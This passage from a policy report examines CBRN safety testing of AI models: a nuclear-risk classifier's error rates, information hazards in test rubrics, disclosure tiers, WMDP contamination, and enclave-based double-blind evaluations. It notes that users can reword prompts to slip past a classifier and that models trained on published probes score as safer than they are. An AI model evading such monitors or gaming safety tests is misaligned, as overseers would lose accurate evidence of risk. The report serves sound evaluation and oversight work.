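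share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of flags would be wrong, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of conversations correctly. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, only about one flag in 2,100 would be correct.

The classifier is still useful as long as a flag only triggers a second look. Anthropic reviews several flagged conversations together in a further step it calls hierarchical summarisation, which correctly identified the Middle East conversations as harmless. Suppose a second step like this dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases. In the same illustration, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half the flags would be correct and a small team could read them all. False alarms would be a much more serious problem if the company banned users or called the police based on the first flag alone.

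The harmful prompts that got through are harder to assess. The 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier passed as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described them as benign conversations wrongly flagged, and now carries a correction. The average detection rate on a set of clear examples would also mean little for a determined user, who could find wording that worked and keep using it.

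Anthropic has one piece of evidence from outside the synthetic set. Some of its own red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is a better test in one respect, because nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic gives no count, and its red-teamers presumably knew less than NNSA's weapons experts about what a dangerous question looks like.

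### What other developers could use

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The method is easy to copy. A developer gets indicators and examples from the government, generates synthetic prompts, and has government experts check the labels. The indicators should also be reusable, because they describe conversations and don't depend on how Claude works. Another company would still need NNSA's agreement, and perhaps staff with the right clearances.

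NNSA can't give a company the classified questions behind the indicators or its reasons for judging an answer dangerous. Another developer could therefore build a similar filter without learning anything about how its own model would have done in NNSA's red-teaming. To find out, the developer would need NNSA to test the model.

The synthetic prompts are the closest thing here to a shared test set. If several developers ran the same prompts through their filters, they could at least compare the filters. Without common prompts, two companies could start from the same indicators and both report 96% accuracy, even if one used much harder prompts.

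No other developer appears to have announced that it uses NNSA's indicators or a classifier built from them. OpenAI is the most obvious candidate because it already works with the weapons laboratories. NNSA (2025) announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* promised that the company would support the laboratories' work on nuclear security and review each use carefully, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on it. But these sources describe using AI for government research, and running the models on a classified network doesn't show that anyone has tested them for misuse.

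Such tests should at least be easier to arrange now than in 2024. NNSA has since set up a cloud system with Amazon Web Services for Secret/Restricted Data, which includes secret information about nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). The agency describes the system as part of its digital modernisation, not as a testing programme, but it could presumably host models from several companies.

By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum largely avoids weapon design and concentrates on the security of civilian nuclear sites. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop a common understanding of threat models, evaluations and safeguards. The workstream's main public product so far is the *Research Update* (2026), which draws on workshops that the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The experts the Forum consulted were most worried about the theft of material that someone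 could use in a nuclear device and about sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation.

This choice makes shared tests more realistic. The Forum lists evaluations that need no sensitive or classified information among its possible next steps, but it hasn't published any. The update mentions classifiers in passing, with a link to Anthropic's work, but doesn't report that any other member has adopted one. The Forum releases material from this workstream only after expert review, so members may have done more in private.

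Secrecy is also a problem for tests that focus on nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum says in the same update that much of the important information about security arrangements and weaknesses at these sites is sensitive or classified, and that developers will struggle to design good tests without it. It adds that some knowledge in biology and chemistry is harmful in itself, whereas the danger in nuclear security usually depends on the defences of a particular site. General-purpose probes are therefore hard to write, since an engineering student and a saboteur could ask the same question about how a type of plant works.

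Relying on a single government agency is risky because a developer that falls out with NNSA has no comparable substitute, whereas it could replace a biosecurity contractor. O'Brien and Toropin, in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, reported that the Trump administration gave that order in February 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. Relations later improved, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reports that a judge sided with the company on 27 August. It isn't publicly clear whether the nuclear testing stopped, continued or resumed.

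### Does nuclear knowledge still hold attackers back?

A sceptic could reasonably question whether this work is worthwhile. The basic science of nuclear weapons is about eighty years old, and much of it is in public libraries. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report on the same workshops, think a terrorist group could possibly build a crude device from public information. The main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, which is mostly in heavily guarded sites. If they are right, a filter on weapons questions protects knowledge that such a group may not need.

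This view has some experimental support. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* found that help from a model led to only limited confirmed increases in risk, mainly for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Anthropic describes its classifier in terms of nuclear weapons and doesn't say whether it covers radiological ones.

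*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, argues that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people needed to design a bomb and conceal the work. That would weaken the usual reply that public information isn't much use to people who can't understand it or put it together. The paper's argument is more convincing for a government than for a terrorist group, since a government may be able to produce its own nuclear material and would then need experts and secrecy. But the argument is a forecast, based on simulating what might happen if AI's help to weapons programmes grew faster than detection improved, and it can't establish how much today's models help.

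Lackner and Kara offer a reply that applies to terrorists too. The experts at their workshops thought the main danger was a model's ability to search huge quantities of public documents about nuclear sites, which most attackers couldn't digest unaided. Some of the experts doubted that this was new, because older software can also sift large amounts of data. The sceptics seem to be right about terrorists and weapon design, but their case seems weaker for governments and the security of nuclear sites.

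Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims because the indicators, prompts and red-teaming results aren't public. NNSA did confirm the labels, which is much better than no outside check, but it also helped build the classifier, so it isn't an independent judge. The need for secrecy justifies only some of these gaps. Anthropic could, without revealing anything about weapons, publish the number of harmful and benign prompts, whether the final ones were new to the classifier, and the share of flags in real use that turned out to be mistaken. NNSA could ask cleared experts who had no part in the project to write new prompts, and publish only the classifier's score.

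## Handling test content that could itself do harm

The law determines much of what NNSA may show a developer. It offers less guidance to people who write biology and chemistry tests, because most of the knowledge they draw on is unclassified. They have to decide for themselves who may see a test, and some parts can be shared more widely than others.

A society of magicians might want to test whether chatbots will give away its members' tricks. One of its test questions asks how a performer can borrow a ring, make it vanish and find it inside a sealed walnut. The question is harmless, since anyone who saw the show could ask it. The marking rubric is more sensitive because it has to include a correct explanation for markers to compare answers with. It also shows which steps matter most, through the points they earn, and which plausible mistakes to avoid, so someone trying to steal the trick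 might learn more from the rubric than from a whole book on magic.

Testers who restrict access to the rubric should also restrict access to the marked answers, because an answer that an expert has given full marks is as useful to a thief as the rubric. Without the marks, a thief who doesn't already know the correct answer can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is right. Marked answers also accumulate quickly. Putting the 1,010 bacterial prompts from Ackerman and colleagues to 30 models would produce about 30,000 answers, with scores showing which ones to trust.

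Even if every question is safe to publish alone, the whole collection shows which knowledge the testers most want to protect. People who want to misuse a model can also use a published ranking to choose which one to ask.

### Why a collection reveals more than its parts

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard arises when someone merely draws attention to especially potent ideas or facts, even if they are already public. An adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the ones most likely to work, so any list that narrows the search helps them.

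The saving can be large. Imagine that library books describe 10,000 old tricks, of which 20 would still fool a modern audience. A thief who tries them in random order will need, on average, about 476 attempts to find the first of the 20:

expected attempts = (10,000 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 476

If a test set contains only methods that work, anyone who steals it is spared the trial and error of finding them, even if every method is already public. A collection can also show how separate pieces fit together, which is why the team that divided a bacterial attack into 117 tasks gives the full list only to vetted users.

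Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. A test-maker who publishes a numbered list with conspicuous gaps makes this mistake. Bostrom set out only to catalogue such hazards, without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it.

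### The industry's three tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological evaluations into tiers by who should see it. An asterisk marks information that may belong in a different tier, depending on the results.

| Tier | Who sees it | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, general methods, profile of participants, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
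| 2. Trusted experts | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, outside facilitators | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, general account of how testers enhanced the model\* |
| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to guard against the risk, sometimes including government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private test sets |

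Public reports on benchmarks should also include one example question, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus. Many experts wanted testers to publish how they had enhanced a model, but the Frontier Model Forum didn't find enough agreement to put that in the public tier.

The caveat on naming the models tested is awkward for shared testing, which exists largely to compare models by name. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers not to draw undue attention to a model that is especially good at producing harmful information and has poor safeguards, but that is the model readers of a ranking most need to know about. The guidance would let testers name a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but tells them to withhold the name if the model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise the risk. It doesn't say which rule takes precedence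 when both apply. Testers may reveal a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit is sensible for a model that its developer can update or withdraw, but people will still have their copies of a downloadable model a year later.

How much to disclose also depends on the test result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they would fill the public record with detailed evidence about safe models and almost none about dangerous ones. Readers who noticed the pattern would start to treat a report with little detail as a warning.

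A shared set of private probes would start in the most restricted tier. The Frontier Model Forum says material in that tier should not be shared even with trusted networks. In a footnote, however, it suggests that evaluators, including those inside AI companies, might share their own test sets through a trusted network such as the Forum itself.

### Comparing methods but not tests

The working group that NTI and Concordia AI set up in August 2026 is much stricter. Under NTI's rules, members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and their analysis must stay general and non-operational. They must not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, weaknesses of particular models, biological protocols or troubleshooting advice. They also must not share restricted material with the names removed.

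Evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States can therefore compare methods there, but not tests. If a Chinese and a British laboratory published different results for the same model, they might discover that one had used a higher reasoning setting, but they couldn't discover a mistake in a private answer key, because one laboratory would have to show the other the question.

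The group can still do useful work. It may outline studies for members to run separately, and it plans an exercise in which members say how they would respond to the same published or hypothetical result. This could show whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept. NTI says the group will publish voluntary reporting conventions, which would make published results easier to compare. Evaluators from rival powers probably couldn't have agreed on much more, but someone else will have to arrange any exchange of probes.

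### Five choices for each item

Test-makers can publish an item, replace it with a harmless proxy, restrict it to vetted users, withhold it entirely, or not write it. WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024, is a useful example because it used almost all of these options.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) complained in *The WMDP Benchmark* that existing tests were private, which limited research into reducing the danger. They spent more than $200,000 on 3,668 multiple-choice questions, more than half of them on cybersecurity, and published them all. To make publication safe, they replaced dangerous knowledge with a precursor, a neighbour or a component of it. For the ring trick, a precursor might be how to hide a coin in the hand, a neighbour might be an older trick that works in a similar way, and a component might be how to seal a walnut. They hoped that a model without this related knowledge would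 also lack the dangerous knowledge.

Researchers have to apply for access to the set of 24,453 biology documents that accompanies the benchmark (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). Restricting access keeps the material available to the people who can use it, but every approved user could leak it.

Li and colleagues also identified 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private set to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. They tested a small open model, Zephyr-7B, before and after applying a technique for removing dangerous knowledge. Its score on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% that guessing would earn. Its scores on the private questions were similar to its public scores both before and after, so they concluded that the proxy was reasonable.

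That evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one small model. The technique was also so imprecise that it removed knowledge of introductory virology, so it might have lowered both scores even if the public questions were a poor guide to what stronger models know about the private ones.

The last option is not to write the item. This is the right choice if nobody has yet worked out the answer, because working it out for the rubric would create the hazard that the test is meant to detect. It is also right if a safer item would reveal the same ability.

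### Deciding about the ring trick

Testers could borrow their procedure for screening harmful content from the WMDP benchmark. Li and colleagues dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two further experts judged every question. Outside lawyers then checked the benchmark against US export controls.

At the society, the writer of the ring probe proposes publishing it. Two reviewers from other societies judge each part without seeing each other's verdicts. Both think the question is harmless. One thinks the rubric is too, because the method is in a book from the 1920s. The other replies that hardly anyone reads the book and the trick still fools people, so publishing the rubric would create an attention hazard.

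A release officer, who writes no items, settles disagreements in favour of the stricter verdict. She withholds the whole probe, because thieves could learn from the question alone which old trick to look up. She also asks the writer for a proxy, and he suggests a coin trick from beginners' books that uses the same kind of misdirection. The society then privately tests several chatbots on both items. If the chatbots that explain the coin trick well are no better than the others at explaining the ring trick, the proxy is useless and the writer has to find another.

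| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | Question: harmless (both reviewers). Rubric: harmless (one), sensitive (one). Marked answers: as for the rubric. |
| Decision | Hold out. The method is in print but obscure, and the trick still works. |
| People | Names of the writer, both reviewers and the release officer |
| Proxy | Coin trick, with the results of the private comparison |
| Copies | Two, both on the society's own computers |
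| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner if somebody publicises the method |

With this record, a later reviewer can challenge the decision without having to guess the reasons for it. The society should keep the record as secure as the rubric, because a list of the most sensitive items, with reasons, would be useful to a thief.

### Contamination

Test-makers also have a reason to keep harmless questions secret. A model may have seen published questions during training, in which case its score partly measures memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce this risk. If a model would get 60% on new questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it will score 72%:

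0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

In a capability evaluation, contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the cautious side. In a safeguard evaluation, it is likely to make the model look safer than it is. A developer that has trained its model to refuse the published prompts can get an excellent score even if the model complies with a reworded request. Safeguard probes therefore need more protection from contamination than capability questions do.

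Who should be kept from seeing test content depends on whether the aim is to prevent misuse or contamination. The Frontier Model Forum's private tier lets developers see private test sets because they are unlikely to build a weapon, but developers also train the models, so they are the first people to exclude if the aim is to prevent contamination. Even if developers aren't given the test set, running the test reveals the prompts to whoever operates the model, unless the testers use something like a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps its data unreadable to the operator.

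One compromise is to publish part of a test and hold out the rest. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, recommends using the held-out part as a control. If a model does much better on the public part, it has probably seen those questions. But the control has to be large. Suppose a model that would otherwise score 60% has memorised 30% of 900 public questions, and the test-maker has held out another 100. The model would score about 72% on the public part and 60% on the held-out part. The 95% margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 10 points, so 100 held-out questions are barely enough to detect even this much memorisation.

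ISED adds that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, so withholding a small share won't greatly reduce the risk. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

### What happened to WMDP

WMDP has been public since March 2024, so any model trained after that may have had it in its training data. Scores have risen. The two strongest open models that Li and colleagues experimented on answered about 75% of the biology questions correctly. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, gpt-oss-120b 86.3% and Qwen3-Coder 83.2%, each plus or minus about two points.

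A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer usefully separate the best models. The biology questions are at least close to saturated, although they still separate strong models from weaker ones such as Code World Model, which scored 78.1%. The chemistry scores are lower, from 64.6% to 76.5%, so there is more room for improvement. But the chemistry set is much smaller, and its margins of error are more than four points either way.

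Some of the biology score also comes from good guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, almost double the score expected from random guessing. They then showed three models only the answer options and discarded the questions that all three got right. This removed 405 of the 1,273 questions, leaving 868. If the models had chosen at random, all three would have been right on about one question in 64, or about 20 in the whole set.

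*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one commercial model's answers were unstable when the answer options were reordered. The study could not rule out contamination and did not check whether the answer keys were correct.

Researchers still use WMDP, but for less ambitious purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a chemistry score but cautions that the score doesn't show whether the model would help someone in a conversation or could apply its knowledge to a task with several steps. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a new technique for removing knowledge from small models, again including Zephyr-7B. This use is sensible because the technique's success depends on how far the score falls. A strong model that scores 86% may know the subject, have seen the questions or be good at multiple-choice tests,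 and readers can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

### The case against secrecy

Outsiders found the longest-answer problem because they could read the questions. A secret test with the same fault could mislead people for years. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to inspect a benchmark's items by hand where possible, but nearly everyone who relies on a secret test's results can't do that, and nobody outside the organisation that runs it can repeat the test. Developers can't dispute the questions if the organisation says their model is dangerous, and neither can the public if it says the model is safe. The organisation therefore has a lot of authority even though nobody can check its work, especially if a government uses its results to delay a release.

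The Frontier Model Forum's guidance favours wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it is safe, whereas ISED recommends that evaluators be as open as possible and make deliberate exceptions. Its exceptions include hazardous datasets, insights from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and questions at risk of contamination. In practice, the two often agree, but they differ on doubtful cases. The Forum's caution seems right for rubrics and marked answers, because nobody can undo a leak. ISED's openness seems right for facts about the test, such as who checked the questions and how often markers disagreed, because it is hard to see how an attacker would use them.

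For CBRN tests, ISED recommends that evaluators keep the questions and answers private but publish how they made and validated them, with a general description and perhaps some invented examples. They might also give the full set to vetted recipients who have a legitimate need for it. This would allow independent review under a confidentiality agreement, which is the best way to find hidden errors. A reviewer could pick 100 items at random and check their answers. If 5% of all the answers in the test were wrong, the chance of finding no mistake would be only about 0.6%. The reviewer must choose the sample, since the test's owner might avoid the weak items. Finding suitable reviewers is harder, because qualified experts are scarce and many of them will know the people who wrote the test.

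Published samples are less informative than they appear, because an owner who publishes one example, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, will naturally pick a good one. A random sample of retired questions would be more informative, but this works only for questions that the owner kept secret to prevent models from training on them, since hazardous questions remain hazardous after they are retired.

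Publishing error rates reveals very little about the test content and takes almost no effort. ISED wants evaluators to report how far people checked any automatic marking, and to give confidence intervals. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not be a real improvement. Evaluators could also publish the share of answer keys that the reviewer found wrong.

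None of this lets an outsider rerun the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests zero-knowledge proofs as a partial substitute. With this mathematical technique, a developer could prove that a particular private model had achieved a stated result without revealing the model. The proof would expose an invented score but not a mistake in the answer key.

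## Running a confidential test on a confidential model

To test a model with secret questions, a tester normally has to send them to the developer's computers, where the model runs. The developer could then read the questions and train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The tester could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside tester who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

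### Who sees what

Five arrangements are possible, and they differ in who can read each secret.

| Arrangement | Prompts | Answers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remote access | Tester and developer | Tester and developer | Developer |
| Remote access with a no-logging promise | Tester; the developer's computers also receive them in readable form, but shouldn't keep them | As for the prompts | Developer |
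| Handing over the model | Tester | Tester | Developer and tester |
| Trusted third party | Tester and third party | Third party, and anyone both sides agree on | Developer and third party |
| Secure enclave, if it works as intended | Tester | Anyone both sides agree on | Developer |

Outside testers have mostly relied on developers' promises, backed by contracts, not to log their prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, says that these safeguards have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. Testers have no way to check this, though it may well be true. Even an honest developer might forget to switch off one log, and the prompts could end up in its training data without anybody noticing.

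A trusted third party solves the problem only if it holds both the questions and the model. If it queries the model through the developer's ordinary connection, the developer still receives the prompts. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a looser role, in which the US government helps to create tests and Scale runs them. Developers could test a model once and choose whether to share the results with a network of government institutes. Governments would not each have to build a laboratory, but a developer could keep a bad result to itself. A third party that held several companies' best models and the most sensitive questions about weapons would be a very attractive target for thieves.

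### Hiding only the answers

A much cheaper idea is to publish the questions and hide the answers. Paul Bricman proposed this in 2023 under the name Hashmarks. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can practically recover the text from the fingerprint. The test-maker publishes each question with the hash of its correct answer. A developer puts the question to its model, hashes the model's answer and checks whether the hashes match. The developer can therefore score its own model without receiving an answer key or showing the model to anyone.

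The answers have to match exactly, so this works for a name or a number but not for free-form advice that experts mark with a rubric. Short answers are also easy to guess. Suppose the drinks company with the secret cola recipe publishes a question whose answer is a single ingredient. A rival lists 2,000 plausible ingredients and hashes each one. Even if the company has chosen a slow hash that takes one second to compute, the rival will have the answer within about 33 minutes. If the answer is three ingredients in the right order, there are 8 billion combinations and the search would take one computer about 250 years. But a model that can produce the recipe might then fail because it wrote "lemon oil" instead of "oil of lemon".

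Someone who gets a doubtful answer from a chatbot can also use published hashes to check whether it is right, by hashing the answer and comparing the result with the published ones. Test-makers keep marked answers secret to prevent this kind of confirmation.

The more basic objection is that the questions reveal information. A rival who reads "Which citrus oil goes in first, and at what temperature?" learns that the order and the temperature both matter. The company could hide its real questions among harmless ones, but nine decoys for every real question would make the rival's search only ten times longer, and an expert might recognise the decoys. Some CBRN questions would be unsafe to publish among any realistic number of decoys. Hashmarks may suit questions that are harmless to read, but a test with hazardous questions has to hide the questions as well as the answers.

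### How an enclave test works

A secure enclave hides its data even from the machine's operator. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how two organisations can use one together. Suppose the society of magicians wants to find out whether a company's secret chatbot will explain the ring trick.

1. Each side makes a mock version of its secret. The society writes fake questions in the same format as the real ones, and the company supplies a dummy model that accepts the same kind of input.
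2. The society writes code to put the questions to the model and collect the answers. It tries the code on the mock versions, then submits it with rules about what the code may use and who will get the results.
3. Both sides read the code and approve it. The company makes sure that it returns answers and not a copy of the weights. The society makes sure that it doesn't send the questions anywhere else.
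4. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed record of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the software it approved, and goes no further if they differ.
5. The company sends the weights and the society sends the real questions, each over an encrypted connection.
6. The enclave runs the code.
7. It releases the agreed results to the agreed people. The society might receive every answer and the company nothing.
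8. The enclave deletes what it holds and shuts down.

Attestation depends on a secret number that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses this secret to sign its records, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts up, it hashes each layer of software, from the first start-up code to the test program. If somebody has changed one line, the hash won't match the expected one. A matching hash is only reassuring if both sides know what the software does, so ideally outsiders can rebuild an identical copy from public source code.

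The chip also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, with a key it creates at the start and destroys at the end. An operator who pulled out the memory would find only scrambled data. Trask and colleagues say this doesn't make spying impossible. The operator and the chip's manufacturer could still break the protection by working together, so both sides have to believe that they won't.

The third step is hard because the company's code for running its model may itself be a trade secret. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that a company could black out parts of its code if the society can use a program to check that those parts use only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

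Cryptography can also do this job without a special chip, but it requires more computation. *TRUCE*, which presents a research system for private benchmarking, describes the added computation as negligible with confidential hardware and "tractable" with cryptography.

### A rehearsal with public material

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. None of the material was secret. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the government's questions. The enclave ran on a rented Microsoft machine with an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip.

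Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people's work took up the remaining 96% or so. The total appears to exclude server setup and getting each organisation's permission to take part. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation.

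The pilot showed that a government body and an AI company could complete all the steps together. It couldn't show that either would trust the enclave with something valuable, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes. The enclave also hid less than a real test would require. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, and Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code. That wouldn't matter for a program that only feeds in questions, but a CBRN test with automatic marking might have its rubric in the code.

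In March 2026 the US government's testing centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security, intellectual property and data protection as possible reasons for confidentiality. According to NIST, the research will inform voluntary standards. NIST gives AI's effect on productivity as an example of something to measure. The agreement could be useful for CBRN tests later, but it doesn't set up a programme of them.

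### The first test with real secrets

In July and August 2026 two organisations used OpenMined's software to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model whose weights are private. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, went first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the testers didn't see the weights.

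Some of the MLCommons prompts were about CBRN weapons or explosives. The rest covered subjects such as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report, doesn't say how many prompts there were, how many were about CBRN, what the exercise cost or how the model scored. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) confirms that nobody published a safety score, and reports that AVERI took no payment for the work.

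The report says that enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's earlier measurements of its chip, not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were the larger burden, as people's time had been in 2024. The partners could reasonably keep the score private in a trial of the method. But they could also have published the number of prompts and the hours of staff time without revealing any questions, and those numbers would be useful to other testers.

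Google's description of the model as "frontier class" is generous, because Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family that was more than a year old by then. It fitted on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the testers would have to protect the connections between the chips as well. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model, and calls for more research on this.

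The security arrangements also fell short of the design. Running the model using only open-source components would have required a great deal of extra engineering, so some of Google's code stayed hidden and outside the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild an identical copy to check its hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

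That last arrangement is awkward because the testers wanted to hide their prompts from Google. An enclave protects its users from whoever operates the machine, and here Google was the operator, the verifier and the owner of the model. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and doing so would probably have taken deliberate effort. But AVERI still had to trust Google more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" implies. Using another company's cloud, as in 2024, would give the testers more independence, but Google would have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre. Having a separate body verify the attestation would be an easier first step.

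To its credit, the technical report states these weaknesses plainly, but all 30 of its authors come from organisations that took part, and half have a Google affiliation. An independent security team that tried to extract the prompts or the weights would provide better evidence.

### Is the problem solved?

Isaac and colleagues write that double-blind evaluations "eliminate this compromise" between exposing the questions and exposing the model. This claim is nearly true of the design but less true of the pilot. Even a perfect enclave would leave unsolved several problems that matter for CBRN testing.

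Running a test confidentially wouldn't make a bad test any better, and it would hide any mistakes in the answer key. *TRUCE* recognises this problem and discusses ways to audit hidden datasets. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cautions that a good grade indicates low risk relative to other models, within the scope of the test, and doesn't mean that a system is free of risk. It also says that real users didn't write its prompts, and that results can differ considerably from how a system actually behaves. MLCommons designed the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, so they are better suited to checking whether a model refuses obvious requests than to measuring how much it could help a chemist. An enclave test with difficult, expert-written CBRN probes would be a more relevant demonstration, but nobody appears to have published one.

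Enclaves can't undo earlier leaks either. If a developer's computers have already received a question in readable form, hiding it next time achieves little. AVERI avoided this problem by using prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. Most existing test sets have no such reserve, and even an unused question can leak from the people who wrote it. The suppliers of the MLCommons prompts had to work under strict non-disclosure terms, which an enclave can't enforce.

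The test may also miss safeguards that aren't part of the model. Developers often use separate filters to check requests and answers, and those filters may run on other machines. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, passes blocked biology requests to an older model. An enclave that held only Fable's main model would give answers that the public never gets. Including the filters and the older model would come closer to testing the product. Either setup could be right, depending on whether the testers want to measure capability or safeguards. *Double Blind Evals* describes the weights and the software for running them but mentions no separate filters. UK AISI notes that Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems instead of just models.

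A related risk is that the developer tests one model and sells another. Beers and Toner list protection against this among the features that OpenMined could add in future. In principle, the developer could run its public service in an enclave too, and users could check that the model there has the same hash as the tested one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already runs language models in this way, with a public policy listing which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it may use. However, the developer would need a new attestation with every update, and some companies update their products often.

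Enclaves make it harder for a developer to refuse outside testing by citing the need to protect its secrets, which Beers and Toner think is no longer a conclusive excuse. But the developer can still refuse to approve the test code, and if it hosts the enclave, it can turn the machine off. Beers and Toner therefore suggest that legislation could require companies to accept some important research projects they would prefer to decline.

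### Telling the developer what went wrong

Complete secrecy would defeat much of the purpose of a safety test. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before release. A developer that learns only that its model failed 5% of a secret test doesn't know what to fix.

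After its test, AVERI decrypted and graded the answers alone, then gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research describes the report as qualitative, with a small quantitative part. This is a sensible compromise, but nobody has published enough detail to tell whether Google could use the report to fix anything.

Testers could disclose some failures and hold back the rest. Suppose the magicians ask 500 questions and the chatbot gives away a trick in 25 of its answers. The society shows the company ten of those failures and keeps the other 15 secret. The company changes the model and they repeat the test. If the new model passes all ten disclosed questions but still fails 14 of the other 15, the company has probably just taught it to recognise the ten. If it fails only one of the 15, the repair probably works more generally. Each round uses up 2% of the questions, because the society never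 uses the ten disclosed ones again after the retest.

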